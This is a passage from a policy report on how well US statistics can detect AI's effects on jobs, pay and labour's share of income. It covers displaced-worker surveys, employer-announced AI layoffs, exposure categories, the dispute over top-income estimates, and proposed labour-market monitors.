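|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.58 million | 3.32 million |
| Position or shift abolished | 37.5% | 44.4% |
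| Employer closed or moved | 36.5% | 32.6% |
| Too little work | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| In work at the time of the survey | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Earning at least as much as before (full-time workers who found another full-time job) | 62% | 49% |

Abolished positions account for about 510,000 of the 746,000 extra displaced workers. The change in their share is probably more than chance, since a rough calculation that assumes some 900 displaced people in the latest sample puts it at between two and three standard errors. Abolished positions would be expected to rise if firms that stayed in business were handing work to AI. But people who lost their jobs in a merger or a round of cost-cutting would give the same answer, and the list of reasons they choose from does not mention AI or technology.

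The figures by industry are also inconclusive. In two industries with high exposure to AI, displacement rose by about two-thirds (finance and insurance) and 45 per cent (professional and technical services). But it also rose by 50 per cent in manufacturing, and it hardly changed in the information industry, which includes software publishing. Some of these figures are based on well under 100 interviews.

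The survey is of little use for studying the young workers who dominate the debate about AI. Only 54,000 of the 3.3 million displaced workers were aged 20 to 24, because few people that age have spent the required three years with one employer. The Bureau doesn't publish employment outcomes for groups smaller than 75,000, so it reports none for this age group. The survey also doesn't count graduates who have yet to be hired, because they haven't lost a job.

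The survey's results also arrive late. Job losses from December 2025 appeared in the results eight months later, but those from January 2024 took 31 months to appear. On the usual schedule, job losses from 2026 will first appear in August 2028.

Surveys could add an inexpensive follow-up question asking whether software or a machine had taken over the work. The answers would be imperfect, because workers often don't know why their job was eliminated. Only 45 per cent of long-tenured displaced workers received written notice, let alone an explanation.

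#### The reasons employers give

Employers know more about why they cut jobs, and some announce their reasons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new work, adds up the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons given. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that figure in October 2026, but the count runs only to the end of July. The total for the year had reached 142,393 by the end of November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. The total for all of 2025 was 54,836.

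The table combines these figures with the totals for all announced cuts in Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' monthly count of job cuts that employers blame on AI jumps because a few large companies' announcements dominate it. The *August Challenger Report* (2026) shows just 142 such cuts in December 2025, but AI was the leading reason for cuts every month from March to July 2026. A technology's effect on employment cannot plausibly fall by three-quarters in August and return in November, as this count did. An official relying on it would have warned of harm in the spring, withdrawn the warning in the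 autumn and issued it again in December.

The count can easily be too high. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers can present the resulting layoffs to investors as modernisation. The firm also counts cuts when employers announce them, which may be years before anybody leaves. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry, and Blumenfeld's only example is Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Some of those workers will retire or resign first, and the company may change its plan.

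There is as much reason to think the count of announced AI job cuts is too low as too high. Small firms seldom announce layoffs, and a firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. Managers who fear a row with staff or politicians can call a cut a restructuring or blame the economy, which was the most cited reason in November. From 2023 to 2025 employers attributed 71,825 cuts to AI. That is about 1 per cent of the 7.4 million people the displaced-worker survey counted for the same years, and the openings survey usually records more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals a month.

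Nobody can say which error is larger, because the count does not independently measure what drove each cut. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers by AI does not show up in the labour data. The announcements may be more useful as evidence of which employers are planning cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, on the consumer goods makers and insurers that now cite AI, as technology companies do. Their cuts, if they happen, will come over several years.

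### Changes inside an occupation

A call-centre worker can keep her job and title while an AI system takes over the simple calls, leaving her with angry customers all day. A staff translator can end up checking machine translations on a lower grade. Neither change would affect the number of people in the occupation. The translator's lower pay might eventually affect average pay, but the strain on the call-centre worker would not appear in any of the main surveys.

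O*NET, the federal database of what each job involves, is updated too slowly to show how jobs are changing. Beech reports that its staff revise each occupation infrequently, from an average sample of 71 observations, and that some of the data date from 2006. It was not designed to track change over time. Most AI exposure scores start from O*NET's task lists, so an occupation that has already changed may be scored on work its members no longer do.

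Federal agencies also revise the official occupation codes only about once a decade, most recently in 2018, and the next revision is due in 2028. Data scientists got their own code only in 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects their number to grow by 35 per cent by 2035. Until a new kind of work has a code, statisticians count the people who do it under an older title or in a catch-all category. If a publisher retrains ten copywriters to edit text written by AI and reclassifies them as editors, the figures show ten lost copywriting jobs, though nobody has left. If the publisher instead keeps their old title but cuts their hours, the number of copywriters stays the same.

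Even where the occupation codes fit, the yearly occupation survey is slow to show recent changes. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 per cent. The estimates for the two years share four of their six rounds of questionnaires, so if employers began cutting these jobs in late 2024, the published fall would understate the actual one.

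The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted a yearly set of extra questions for the household survey. Interviewers would ask people who use generative AI at work whether it had replaced tasks they used to do without it, and whether their immediate team had grown or shrunk because of it in the past six months. The answers would be the first regular official evidence on how AI changes existing jobs. They would come only from people who use AI in their current job, so they would miss those whom AI had pushed out of work.

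### Freelancers and contractors

A hypothetical freelance illustrator earned $50,000 from magazines and publishers last year but earns $30,000 this year because her clients now generate most of their pictures with AI. The payroll survey, quarterly wage records, unemployment claims and displaced-worker survey all leave her out because she is self-employed. The monthly household survey still counts her as employed.

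Clients tell the tax authority what they pay a contractor, but researchers have to wait one to two years to use those records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics occasionally adds questions about contract and temporary work to the household survey, but not often enough to catch a sudden fall in such work. Beech notes that many employers wrongly classify their employees as contractors, which removes those workers from both the wage records and unemployment insurance.

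AI's effects may appear first in work of this kind, because a client can stop commissioning without dismissing anyone. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that much activity on freelance marketplaces falls outside conventional reporting, and that officials may pay to train people in skills that AI has already displaced. It proposes an index of how much of each occupation's skills, valued by wages, AI tools can perform. The total comes to 11.7 per cent of US wages. But the index measures what AI could do, so it would be the same whether the illustrator had lost two-fifths of her income or none. Quicker access to the tax records, or regular figures from the marketplaces, would come much closer to measuring her loss.

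### Remedies under way

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has completed one new measure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It published the categories on 27 August 2026, alongside its ten-year employment projections. According to TechInformed, the Bureau combined five outside sources, three that estimate what AI could do and two that draw on what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The very high category has 206 occupations.

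An official set of categories gives researchers a common starting point, but it does not show whether any employer has adopted AI, and the Bureau warns against reading the categories as forecasts of job losses. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but the Bureau projects that by 2035 customer service jobs will fall by 5 per cent, or 141,800, while web developer jobs will grow by nearly 4 per cent. The categories do not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them, which is the distinction that matters most for harm.

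In July 2026 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) launched a tracker, built with the research centre California Policy Lab, that uses exposure scores to follow unemployment claims by workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The EDD's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes the tracker as the first of its kind in the country and says the state is working to combine its data with measures like the federal ones. Like any measure based on claims, the tracker would miss a hiring freeze.

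Since March 2025, New York State has asked larger firms filing mass-layoff notices whether new technology or automation was a reason. According to early press reports, no employer had answered yes. Nationwide, employers publicly attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025. The two counts cover different employers, but the contrast suggests that firms are more willing to blame AI for layoffs when speaking to investors than on a government form. Without checks on the answers, the question is unlikely to produce a usable statistical series.

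Congress attached a directive to the 2026 budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, including lost and new jobs. That spring, nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the statistical agencies to press for better data and named three surveys that could provide it. The Foundation for American Innovation has reviewed their suggestions.

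The Foundation proposes adding three monthly questions to the household survey, asking whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Economists could then compare the answers with the same person's job, hours and pay, instead of guessing AI use from an occupation's exposure score. The Foundation concedes that workers can say little about their firms' plans. The Bureau has not yet added any such questions.

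The senators also wanted the openings survey to cover the occupations and pay of people who are hired or leave. The Foundation advises against this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and a longer form could lead more of them to stop responding. It therefore prefers enhanced wage records.

The third survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, follows the same people for decades through repeated interviews and will start with a new group in 2027. The Bureau was already designing the questionnaire when the Foundation wrote in June 2026, so any questions about AI had to be added quickly. The answers would be valuable for studying careers but would come too late for an early warning. The previous group were aged 12 to 16 when the Bureau selected them, and if the new members are as young, most will not look for graduate jobs until the 2030s.

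Beech names two bipartisan bills that would go further by requiring new federal data on AI and jobs, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Warner and Hawley's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from November 2025, would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would also have to report posts they had decided not to fill because of AI, which no official source now counts. All three bills were still proposals in the summer of 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

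A reporting law would also rely on employers to explain their own motives. A company that left 50 clerical posts vacant would have to say how many it would have filled without AI, and it may not know. The law would work best with a definition an auditor could check, such as whether software now does the tasks of the vacant post. Without one, employers' reports could be as empty as New York's.

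## Pay, profits and workers' share of income

Even a perfect count of layoffs and unfilled posts would miss the harm if workers kept their jobs but their pay fell behind output. Suppose a country has 10 million workers earning $60,000 a year each and a national income of $1,000 billion, so labour's share is 60 per cent. Over five years AI raises output per worker by 10 per cent after inflation, while real pay rises by 2 per cent and employment stays the same. National income rises to $1,100 billion and the wage bill to $612 billion, so labour's share falls to 55.6 per cent. The owners' income grows by 22 per cent. If pay had kept up with output, each worker would be earning $4,800 a year more.

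Nobody in this country has lost a job or claimed a benefit, and anyone surveyed would report a small pay rise. Workers are worse off only in comparison with the larger rise they might have had, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a smaller share of a larger total is a harm. Most of the gain goes to a fairly small number of owners as profits, which pay surveys do not cover.

Income can also move from some workers to others. If executives' pay doubles while clerks' pay falls, labour's share may not change, because an executive's salary counts as labour income. Economists therefore need to know both how pay differs between workers and how income is divided between workers and owners. The US sources differ greatly in how quickly they provide this information.

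| Measure | How often | Usual delay | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings by percentile, from the household survey | Quarterly | About three weeks | Very small |
| Average hourly earnings, from the payroll survey | Monthly | About three weeks | Usually a few cents |
| Employment Cost Index | Quarterly | About one month | Mainly seasonal factors |
| Labour share | Quarterly | About five weeks | Half a percentage point for early 2026 |
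| Distribution of personal income (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | Yearly | About a year | As tax data replace projections |
| Distribution of household income (Congressional Budget Office) | Yearly | About three years | When methods change |
| Academic estimates of top incomes, from tax records | Yearly | Two years or more | When methods change, sometimes substantially |

### Pay by percentile

A tenth of workers earn less than the 10th percentile of pay. If AI were lowering clerks' pay while specialists' pay rose, the gap between the lower and upper percentiles would widen. The household survey can show this within weeks, but interviewers ask about pay in only two of a household's eight interviews, so each month's pay figures cover about a quarter of the sample. Many people decline to answer, and the Census Bureau fills in their pay with that of a similar worker who answered.

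The survey is least reliable on the pay of the highest earners. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau capped weekly pay at $2,884.61 for about 25 years in the files it gave researchers. A software engineer whose pay rose from $4,000 to $8,000 a week would have appeared to earn the same amount throughout. The Bureau now replaces the highest 3 per cent of earnings with their average, which keeps the total but hides the differences among those workers. Researchers who match survey answers to tax or social security records also find that high earners tend to report less than they earn. It is therefore reasonable to use the percentiles to look for falling pay among clerks, but they are poorly suited to finding out who gained.

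### Average pay when the lowest-paid lose their jobs

Average pay rises when low-paid workers leave the payroll, as at the consulting firm that stopped replacing its junior analysts, and the rise can hide a pay cut for those who remain. In a hypothetical town, 40 people earn $20 an hour and 60 earn $40, all working the same hours, so average pay is $32. If the 40 lower-paid workers lost their jobs, the average would rise even if the other 60 took a pay cut, as long as they still earned more than $32 an hour.

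| | Lower-paid workers | Higher-paid workers | Average hourly pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | $32.00 | |
| Ten lower-paid workers lose their jobs | 30 | 60 | $33.33 | +4.2% |
| The same, and everyone left takes a 3% pay cut | 30 | 60 | $32.33 | +1.0% |
| Ten higher-paid workers lose their jobs instead | 40 | 50 | $31.11 | −2.8% |

In the third row, every worker is worse off than at the start, but average pay has risen. In April 2020, US employers cut more than 20 million jobs, many of them low-paid jobs in restaurants and shops, and the first estimate of average hourly earnings showed a rise of 4.7 per cent that month. Nobody mistook that for good news during a pandemic, but a slow fall in the hiring of juniors could raise the average by a tenth of a per cent at a time without anyone noticing why.

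The Employment Cost Index avoids most of this because the Bureau of Labor Statistics holds the mix of jobs fixed. In the town, it would show no change in the second and fourth rows and a fall of 3 per cent in the third. But if a $40 analyst loses her job to AI and takes one at $20, her pay halves but the index stays the same, because neither job pays less than before. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker comes closer to measuring her loss because it compares the same person's pay twelve months apart. However, it covers only people who have a job at both dates, so it would leave her out if she were still looking for work.

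### The quarterly labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main measure of the labour share covers non-farm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of US output. As in the British estimates, the share is the wage bill divided by the value of output, so it falls when firms' prices rise faster than their unit labour costs (what they pay workers for each unit they produce), whatever the reason.

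Labour's share of income can fall for reasons other than automation. In the second quarter of 2026, unit labour costs grew at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent and output prices at 7.0 per cent, according to the August release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labour's share moves with the ratio of the two, so it fell by about 1.4 per cent in the quarter, from 53.6 to 52.9 per cent. Oil prices drove inflation in those months. When oil prices rise, an oil company can make far more profit without changing how anybody works, so an official who attributed the whole fall to automation would probably have been wrong.

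Revisions are large compared with the changes that matter. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a labour share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. By the autumn that figure was 53.6, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the second quarter only from 52.9 to 52.8, the figure in the title of its *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. But it later raised its estimate of growth in unit labour costs for that quarter from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent and then cut it to 0.9.

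The December issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 52.7 per cent for the third quarter, apparently down only 0.1 points from the second. It also reports that unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 2.0 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent in the quarter. Unless firms' prices also fell, the share must have dropped by at least a quarter of a point, so the Bureau must have raised its second-quarter figure to about 53 per cent or more. Comparing the headline figures in successive releases therefore gives the wrong size for the change.

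Productivity figures, which people might take as an early sign of AI, are revised even more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put third-quarter growth at 3.6 per cent and a month later at 4.9 per cent, because output had grown faster than it first estimated. In March 2026, a month after the payroll benchmark removed hundreds of thousands of jobs that had never existed, the Bureau cut its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Its output estimates stayed the same, so measured productivity rose. The government shutdown also delayed the release for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, to 8 January 2026, according to the Productivity Institute.

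### How definitions move the share

#### Income from self-employment

A self-employed plumber's income pays for both her work and her equipment. No record shows how much is for each, so statisticians have to choose a rule for dividing it. Suppose employees receive 50 of every 100 dollars of business income, companies and landlords receive 35, and the self-employed receive 15. Suppose also that the self-employed work 12 hours for every 100 hours that employees work.

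| Rule for self-employed income | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Count none of it as pay | 50% |
| Assume the self-employed earn employees' hourly pay | 56% |
| Divide it in the same proportion as other income | 59% |
| Count all of it as pay | 65% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the second rule. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that about a third of the long decline in the published labour share came from this rule, which increasingly understated what the self-employed earned from their work.

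For freelancers who lose income to AI, the rule works in the opposite direction. If the illustrator who lost $20,000 of her yearly income works the same hours as before, the Bureau's method still credits her with an employee's hourly pay, so it treats her entire loss as a fall in the return on her business. Total income falls but estimated pay does not, so labour's share rises slightly.

The Commerce Department publishes a figure close to the first rule. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, about three percentage points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' share for the same quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received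 less than half. The Commerce Department's figure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, and leaves out the self-employed.

#### Software and research

National accountants used to treat a company's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began counting software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013. For example, a hypothetical company sells $100 million of services and pays $60 million in wages, including $10 million to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old treatment, value added is $100 million and labour's share is 60 per cent. Under the new one, the software adds $10 million to output, which belongs to the owners. Value added rises to $110 million and labour's share falls to 54.5 per cent, although wages are unchanged.

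Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that counting software and other intellectual property as investment accounts for the entire long-run fall in the US labour share. Counting software this way is sensible because it produces income for years, but it also loses value. If a company with $100 million of income pays its workers $60 million, labour's share is 60 per cent. Counting $10 million of its software spending as investment raises its income to $110 million and lowers labour's share to about 55 per cent. If $10 million of its older software becomes obsolete in the same year, its income after depreciation is $100 million again and labour's share returns to 60 per cent.

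Companies are spending huge sums on AI models and on computers that may be obsolete within a few years. The usual labour share is measured before depreciation, so it counts the income needed to replace these assets as income to capital. It could therefore fall during an AI investment boom even if no worker had lost pay. A share measured after depreciation would fall by less.

### The dispute over top incomes

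Labour's share of income does not show who receives the rest. Nearly everyone with a high income has to file a tax return, but two teams of economists who have had access to the tax records for years still disagree about whether the share of income going to the top 1 per cent has risen much since 1960.

Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* compares two estimates of the top 1 per cent's share of US income after taxes and benefits. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, of the Paris School of Economics and Berkeley, found that the share rose from 9 per cent in 1960 to 15 per cent in 2019. Gerald Auten, of the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, found a rise from 8 to 9 per cent. The gap between the two estimates for 2019 is six per cent of national income, or about $1.1 trillion.

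Neither team disputes that on tax returns, the top 1 per cent's share of reported income, excluding capital gains, rose from 8.0 per cent in 1979 to 17.6 per cent in 2019. They disagree about income that does not appear on individual returns, such as profits that companies keep or that tax law exempts. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Auten and Splinter (2024) argue that estimates based on returns alone are biased because tax rules and society have changed and some kinds of income are missing. After their adjustments, the top 1 per cent's pre-tax share rises by less than in other studies, and growing benefits and more progressive taxes remove most of the remaining rise.

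#### What separates the two estimates

*Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2026), a comment with the same main title as the work it criticises, traces three-quarters of the gap to eight assumptions. The table lists the main ones that affect income before tax. The last column shows how much of the difference in trend between 1979 and 2019 each explains.

| Income that no individual return shows | Piketty, Saez and Zucman give it to | Auten and Splinter give it to | Part of the gap |
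|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed profits of partnerships and S-corporations (companies whose profits go on their owners' tax returns) | The owners of those businesses | Mostly sole traders and shareholders in ordinary companies | 41% |
| Earnings inside pension funds, and profits companies keep | Members of pension plans that hold assets, and estimated owners of shares | Partly members of plans with no assets, and mainly people who report dividends | 16% |
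| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | Nobody in particular | Consumers, as extra income before tax | 12% |

Differences over tax evasion explain another 5 per cent, and many smaller choices make up the rest.

Partnerships account for the largest difference. US tax law lets a business deduct the cost of equipment and property much faster than the assets wear out. A property partnership with a real profit of $10 million might deduct an extra $6 million and report only $4 million. In 2019 sole traders and partnerships together deducted $642 billion, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis put the true wear and tear at $278 billion. The remaining $364 billion is real income on which nobody paid tax that year. The national accounts include it, so anyone dividing up national income has to decide who received it.

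Auten and Splinter divided this untaxed income in proportion to the depreciation and similar deductions on individual returns. Piketty and colleagues object that partnerships produced all of the untaxed income but only 5 per cent of those deductions; sole traders' extra deductions were slightly negative. The top 1 per cent receive 60 to 70 per cent of partnership income but only about 15 per cent of sole traders' income. Piketty and colleagues calculate that Auten and Splinter's method gives the top 1 per cent about 11 per cent of the partnerships' extra deductions, which came to 2.2 per cent of national income. Giving them 65 per cent instead would raise their share of national income by more than a percentage point.

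Piketty and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on this point, because it concerns where the deductions arose, which tax and national accounts totals can show. But they also rely on an assumption when they assign the untaxed income first to people who reported partnership losses and then to those who reported profits. They reason that businesses with heavy equipment and large deductions often report losses. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because partnerships can belong to other companies, trusts and foreigners through long chains, and their returns show only the deductions that tax law allows.

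Other differences are matters of judgement. Auten and Splinter divide half of government spending on things such as defence, schools and roads equally among all residents. That half came to 8 per cent of national income in 2019, so the top 1 per cent received 0.08 points of national income. If it were divided in proportion to people's other income, a group with 15 per cent of income would receive 1.2 points. Piketty and colleagues use the proportional method and attribute 15 per cent of the difference in after-tax trends to this choice. Most inequality studies leave this spending out, but treating a school as worth the same to every resident is defensible.

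#### The exchange so far

Saez and Zucman argued in 2020 that an earlier version of Auten and Splinter's work had treated legal deductions as tax evasion. Auten and Splinter then separated the two. In December 2023, shortly before the final article appeared, Piketty, Saez and Zucman objected in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)* that the result still depended on hidden income having become much more equal while reported income became much less equal. Auten and Splinter replied that their approach followed the data and that other assumptions changed the top share very little. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), sided with Auten and Splinter and complained that the critics had ignored answers already in print.

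The latest comment, from August 2026, repeats that the revised method has barely changed the outcome, since only 10 to 15 per cent of the extra deductions go to the top 1 per cent in both versions. The dispute is still about 2019. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* adds that Auten and Splinter's series also differs somewhat from the Congressional Budget Office's. That is some evidence against their series, though the Budget Office also has to make assumptions.

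*Measuring Income Inequality*, a review of both estimates, explains why more data may not end the argument. Tax returns show the income of actual individuals, but they cover a shrinking share of total income. The broader estimate covers all income, but economists have to decide who received the income that no return shows. Gains from AI could well be mainly income of that kind. A technology company that keeps its profits instead of paying dividends adds nothing to its shareholders' tax returns until they sell their shares, and an investment partnership that builds data centres can immediately deduct much of their cost from its taxable income.

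### Monthly estimates of who gains

Thomas Blanchet, Saez and Zucman tried to remove the delay of two years or more. Their Realtime Inequality project, described in a 2022 paper, makes monthly estimates of how income growth is divided between income groups and updates them within hours of each quarterly release of the national accounts.

The method starts with the latest yearly files, in which each record represents a number of adults and lists their wages, dividends, business income and so on. It then updates the number of people in work and the distribution of wages, using the monthly household survey and the quarterly count of jobs and pay. Finally, it scales each type of income up or down to match its total in the newest national accounts. If total dividends have risen by 5 per cent, it raises every record's dividends by 5 per cent.

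They tested the method by applying it to past years back to 1976, and judged the results a good match for the yearly estimates based on tax records. This is a fair test of the quick updating, but it could not reveal a mistake in how untaxed income is divided, because both series divide it in the way that Piketty, Saez and Zucman prefer. Auten and Splinter could therefore reject the results because of that division, even if they accepted the updating.

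The method must also assume that people's shares of each type of capital income have not changed since the last tax records, so it would quickly detect a shift from wages to profits but would detect profits going to fewer people much later. Suppose profits rise from 15 to 18 per cent of national income and wages fall from 60 to 57. If the top 1 per cent receive half of profits and a tenth of wages, their income from the two rises by 1.2 per cent of national income, and the monthly estimates would show that rise. But if AI also concentrated profits in fewer companies, so that the top 1 per cent received 60 per cent of them, their income would rise by another 1.8 per cent of national income, which would not appear in the estimates until the tax records arrived.

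### The latest figures and AI

The labour share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Output of non-farm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent with no increase in hours. Over the year, productivity rose by 2.4 per cent, real hourly compensation by 0.7 per cent, and non-financial companies' profit per unit of output by 18.7 per cent. This is roughly what the first stage of an AI-driven shift would look like, with income moving to owners while employment stays steady.

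Economists have mostly attributed the rise in productivity to causes other than AI. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits investment in equipment and research, along with workers staying in their jobs long enough to get better at them. In Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, most of it before the AI boom. Daco thinks AI has so far contributed mainly by concentrating income in fewer firms. Profits have also risen well outside the technology industry. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026 they rose by 303 per cent in computers and electronics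 and 590 per cent in fossil fuels.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has linked AI to a lower labour share of income only as a possibility. His July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), allowed that lower- and middle-income workers might gain most from AI. In November he warned that if a handful of companies came to dominate, income could flow to the owners of technology that replaces workers, pushing labour's share down further. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he saw relatively little displacement so far. It also reports that labour's share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, which means much of the fall came before anyone used generative AI.

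Goldschlag cites firm-level research using the Census Bureau's business surveys that found firms using AI had lower labour shares than others, as well as higher productivity and wages. But large, productive firms tend to have low labour shares anyway and are quicker to adopt new technology, so the comparison does not show that AI lowered labour shares. Most of the data also predate chatbots.

The time AI saves gives a rough idea of how far it could have lowered labour's share. If all the time it was saving by mid-2026 (2.17 per cent of working hours, by Bick and colleagues' estimate) had become extra output and owners had kept every dollar of it, labour's share would have fallen from 55.6 per cent, the average for this decade according to Al-Eqtisadiah, to about 54.4 per cent. That fall of 1.2 points is less than half the actual difference between the average and the latest figure. AI's effect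 could have been larger, because the calculation leaves out software that replaces workers outright, but owners are unlikely to have kept all the gains. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, the fall is about a third of a point a year. At that pace, it would take about eighteen months to match the half-point revision to the figure for the first quarter of 2026.

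## Monitoring systems and when to raise the alarm

Official statistics can take a long time to show harm, so economists and governments have started to build monitors from faster or more detailed data. Some are already running and others are only proposed. To be useful as a warning, each monitor also needs an alarm rule, which is a decision made in advance about how bad a number must get before somebody acts.

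### Payroll records, job adverts and AI usage

The fastest monitor of jobs by age and occupation is the Canaries Dashboard, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP. The monthly dashboard extends the payroll study that found a gap among workers aged 22 to 25. It follows 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. The June 2026 edition used records up to April, so its figures were about two months old.

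The Lab keeps only firms that used ADP throughout the five years, so that a customer switching to another payroll company does not look like a mass layoff. But the rule also removes every firm that opened or closed during that time. If AI drove a translation agency out of business, the agency would disappear from the whole series and the dashboard would show no loss. Jobs at new firms are missing too, so the error could go either way. The comparison group, the least exposed fifth of occupations, is also small. It holds 6.4 per cent of the sample's jobs, or about 22,000 workers aged 22 to 25 if young people are as common there as elsewhere. The Lab offers the dashboard as an early signal and says that it does not represent the whole labour market.

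Job adverts can change even sooner, because an employer stops advertising before its payroll shrinks. The consulting firm that froze junior hiring in January would have stopped posting vacancies that month, and companies such as Lightcast and Indeed collect adverts continuously. However, many adverts never lead to a hire, and employers fill many jobs without advertising them. Changes in adverts can also be hard to interpret, as the dispute over the fall in adverts for software developers shows.

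AI companies can see tasks moving to AI before jobs are lost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted samples of conversations by the kind of work people were doing. Goldschlag reports that in Anthropic's first such analysis, software development and writing made up about half of all use. But each company sees only its own customers, and none can tell whether a customer later dismissed anyone. The companies also choose what to publish, and their interests could bias the results in either direction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Peter McCrory had so far seen no significant effect on the US labour market. A month earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

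Records of what firms buy are another source. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, found that 48 per cent of its business customers were paying for AI in February 2026. The Census Bureau's survey put AI use at 18 per cent of firms in the same month. Goldschlag reports estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 per cent. Ramp's customers are not typical, but its records can show shifts in spending that official statistics miss. In a study that Goldschlag cites, firms that relied on online freelance marketplaces spent less there as they spent more on AI. Data on such spending might be the first to reflect losses like that of the illustrator whose income fell by two-fifths.

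Official adoption figures can also jump because a survey question changes. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stoped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share saying yes rose from 10 to 17 per cent. The new wording would have triggered an alarm tied to the speed of adoption.

### Two designs for a national monitor

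The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), by Sam Manning of the research centre GovAI, proposes that the Labor Department combine anonymised usage figures from AI developers with data on pay and hiring from companies such as ADP, LinkedIn and Indeed. Statistical agencies would add questions about AI to their surveys. A small committee of economists would analyse the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

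Goldschlag's design for the Economic Innovation Group relies more on records that the government already holds. It centres on the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, in which the Census Bureau uses states' wage records to count hires and departures by industry, place and age. Goldschlag would link the wage records to firms' survey answers about AI and add each worker's occupation. The occupations could come from workers' tax returns, which already list them, or from employers, which Washington State already requires to report them.

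Goldschlag and Manning disagree about whether monitoring needs private payroll data. Goldschlag puts the lag of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators at about three quarters (longer than the four to six months that Beech gives for the underlying wage records) and considers this fast enough that partnerships with payroll companies are unnecessary. That seems too slow for an alarm. A hiring freeze that began in January would affect first-quarter figures published around the end of the year, whereas payroll data could show its effects by spring. Manning's approach is therefore better for raising an alarm, and Goldschlag's is better for checking it, because the wage records cover nearly all employers and do not depend on a company's willingness to keep sharing data.

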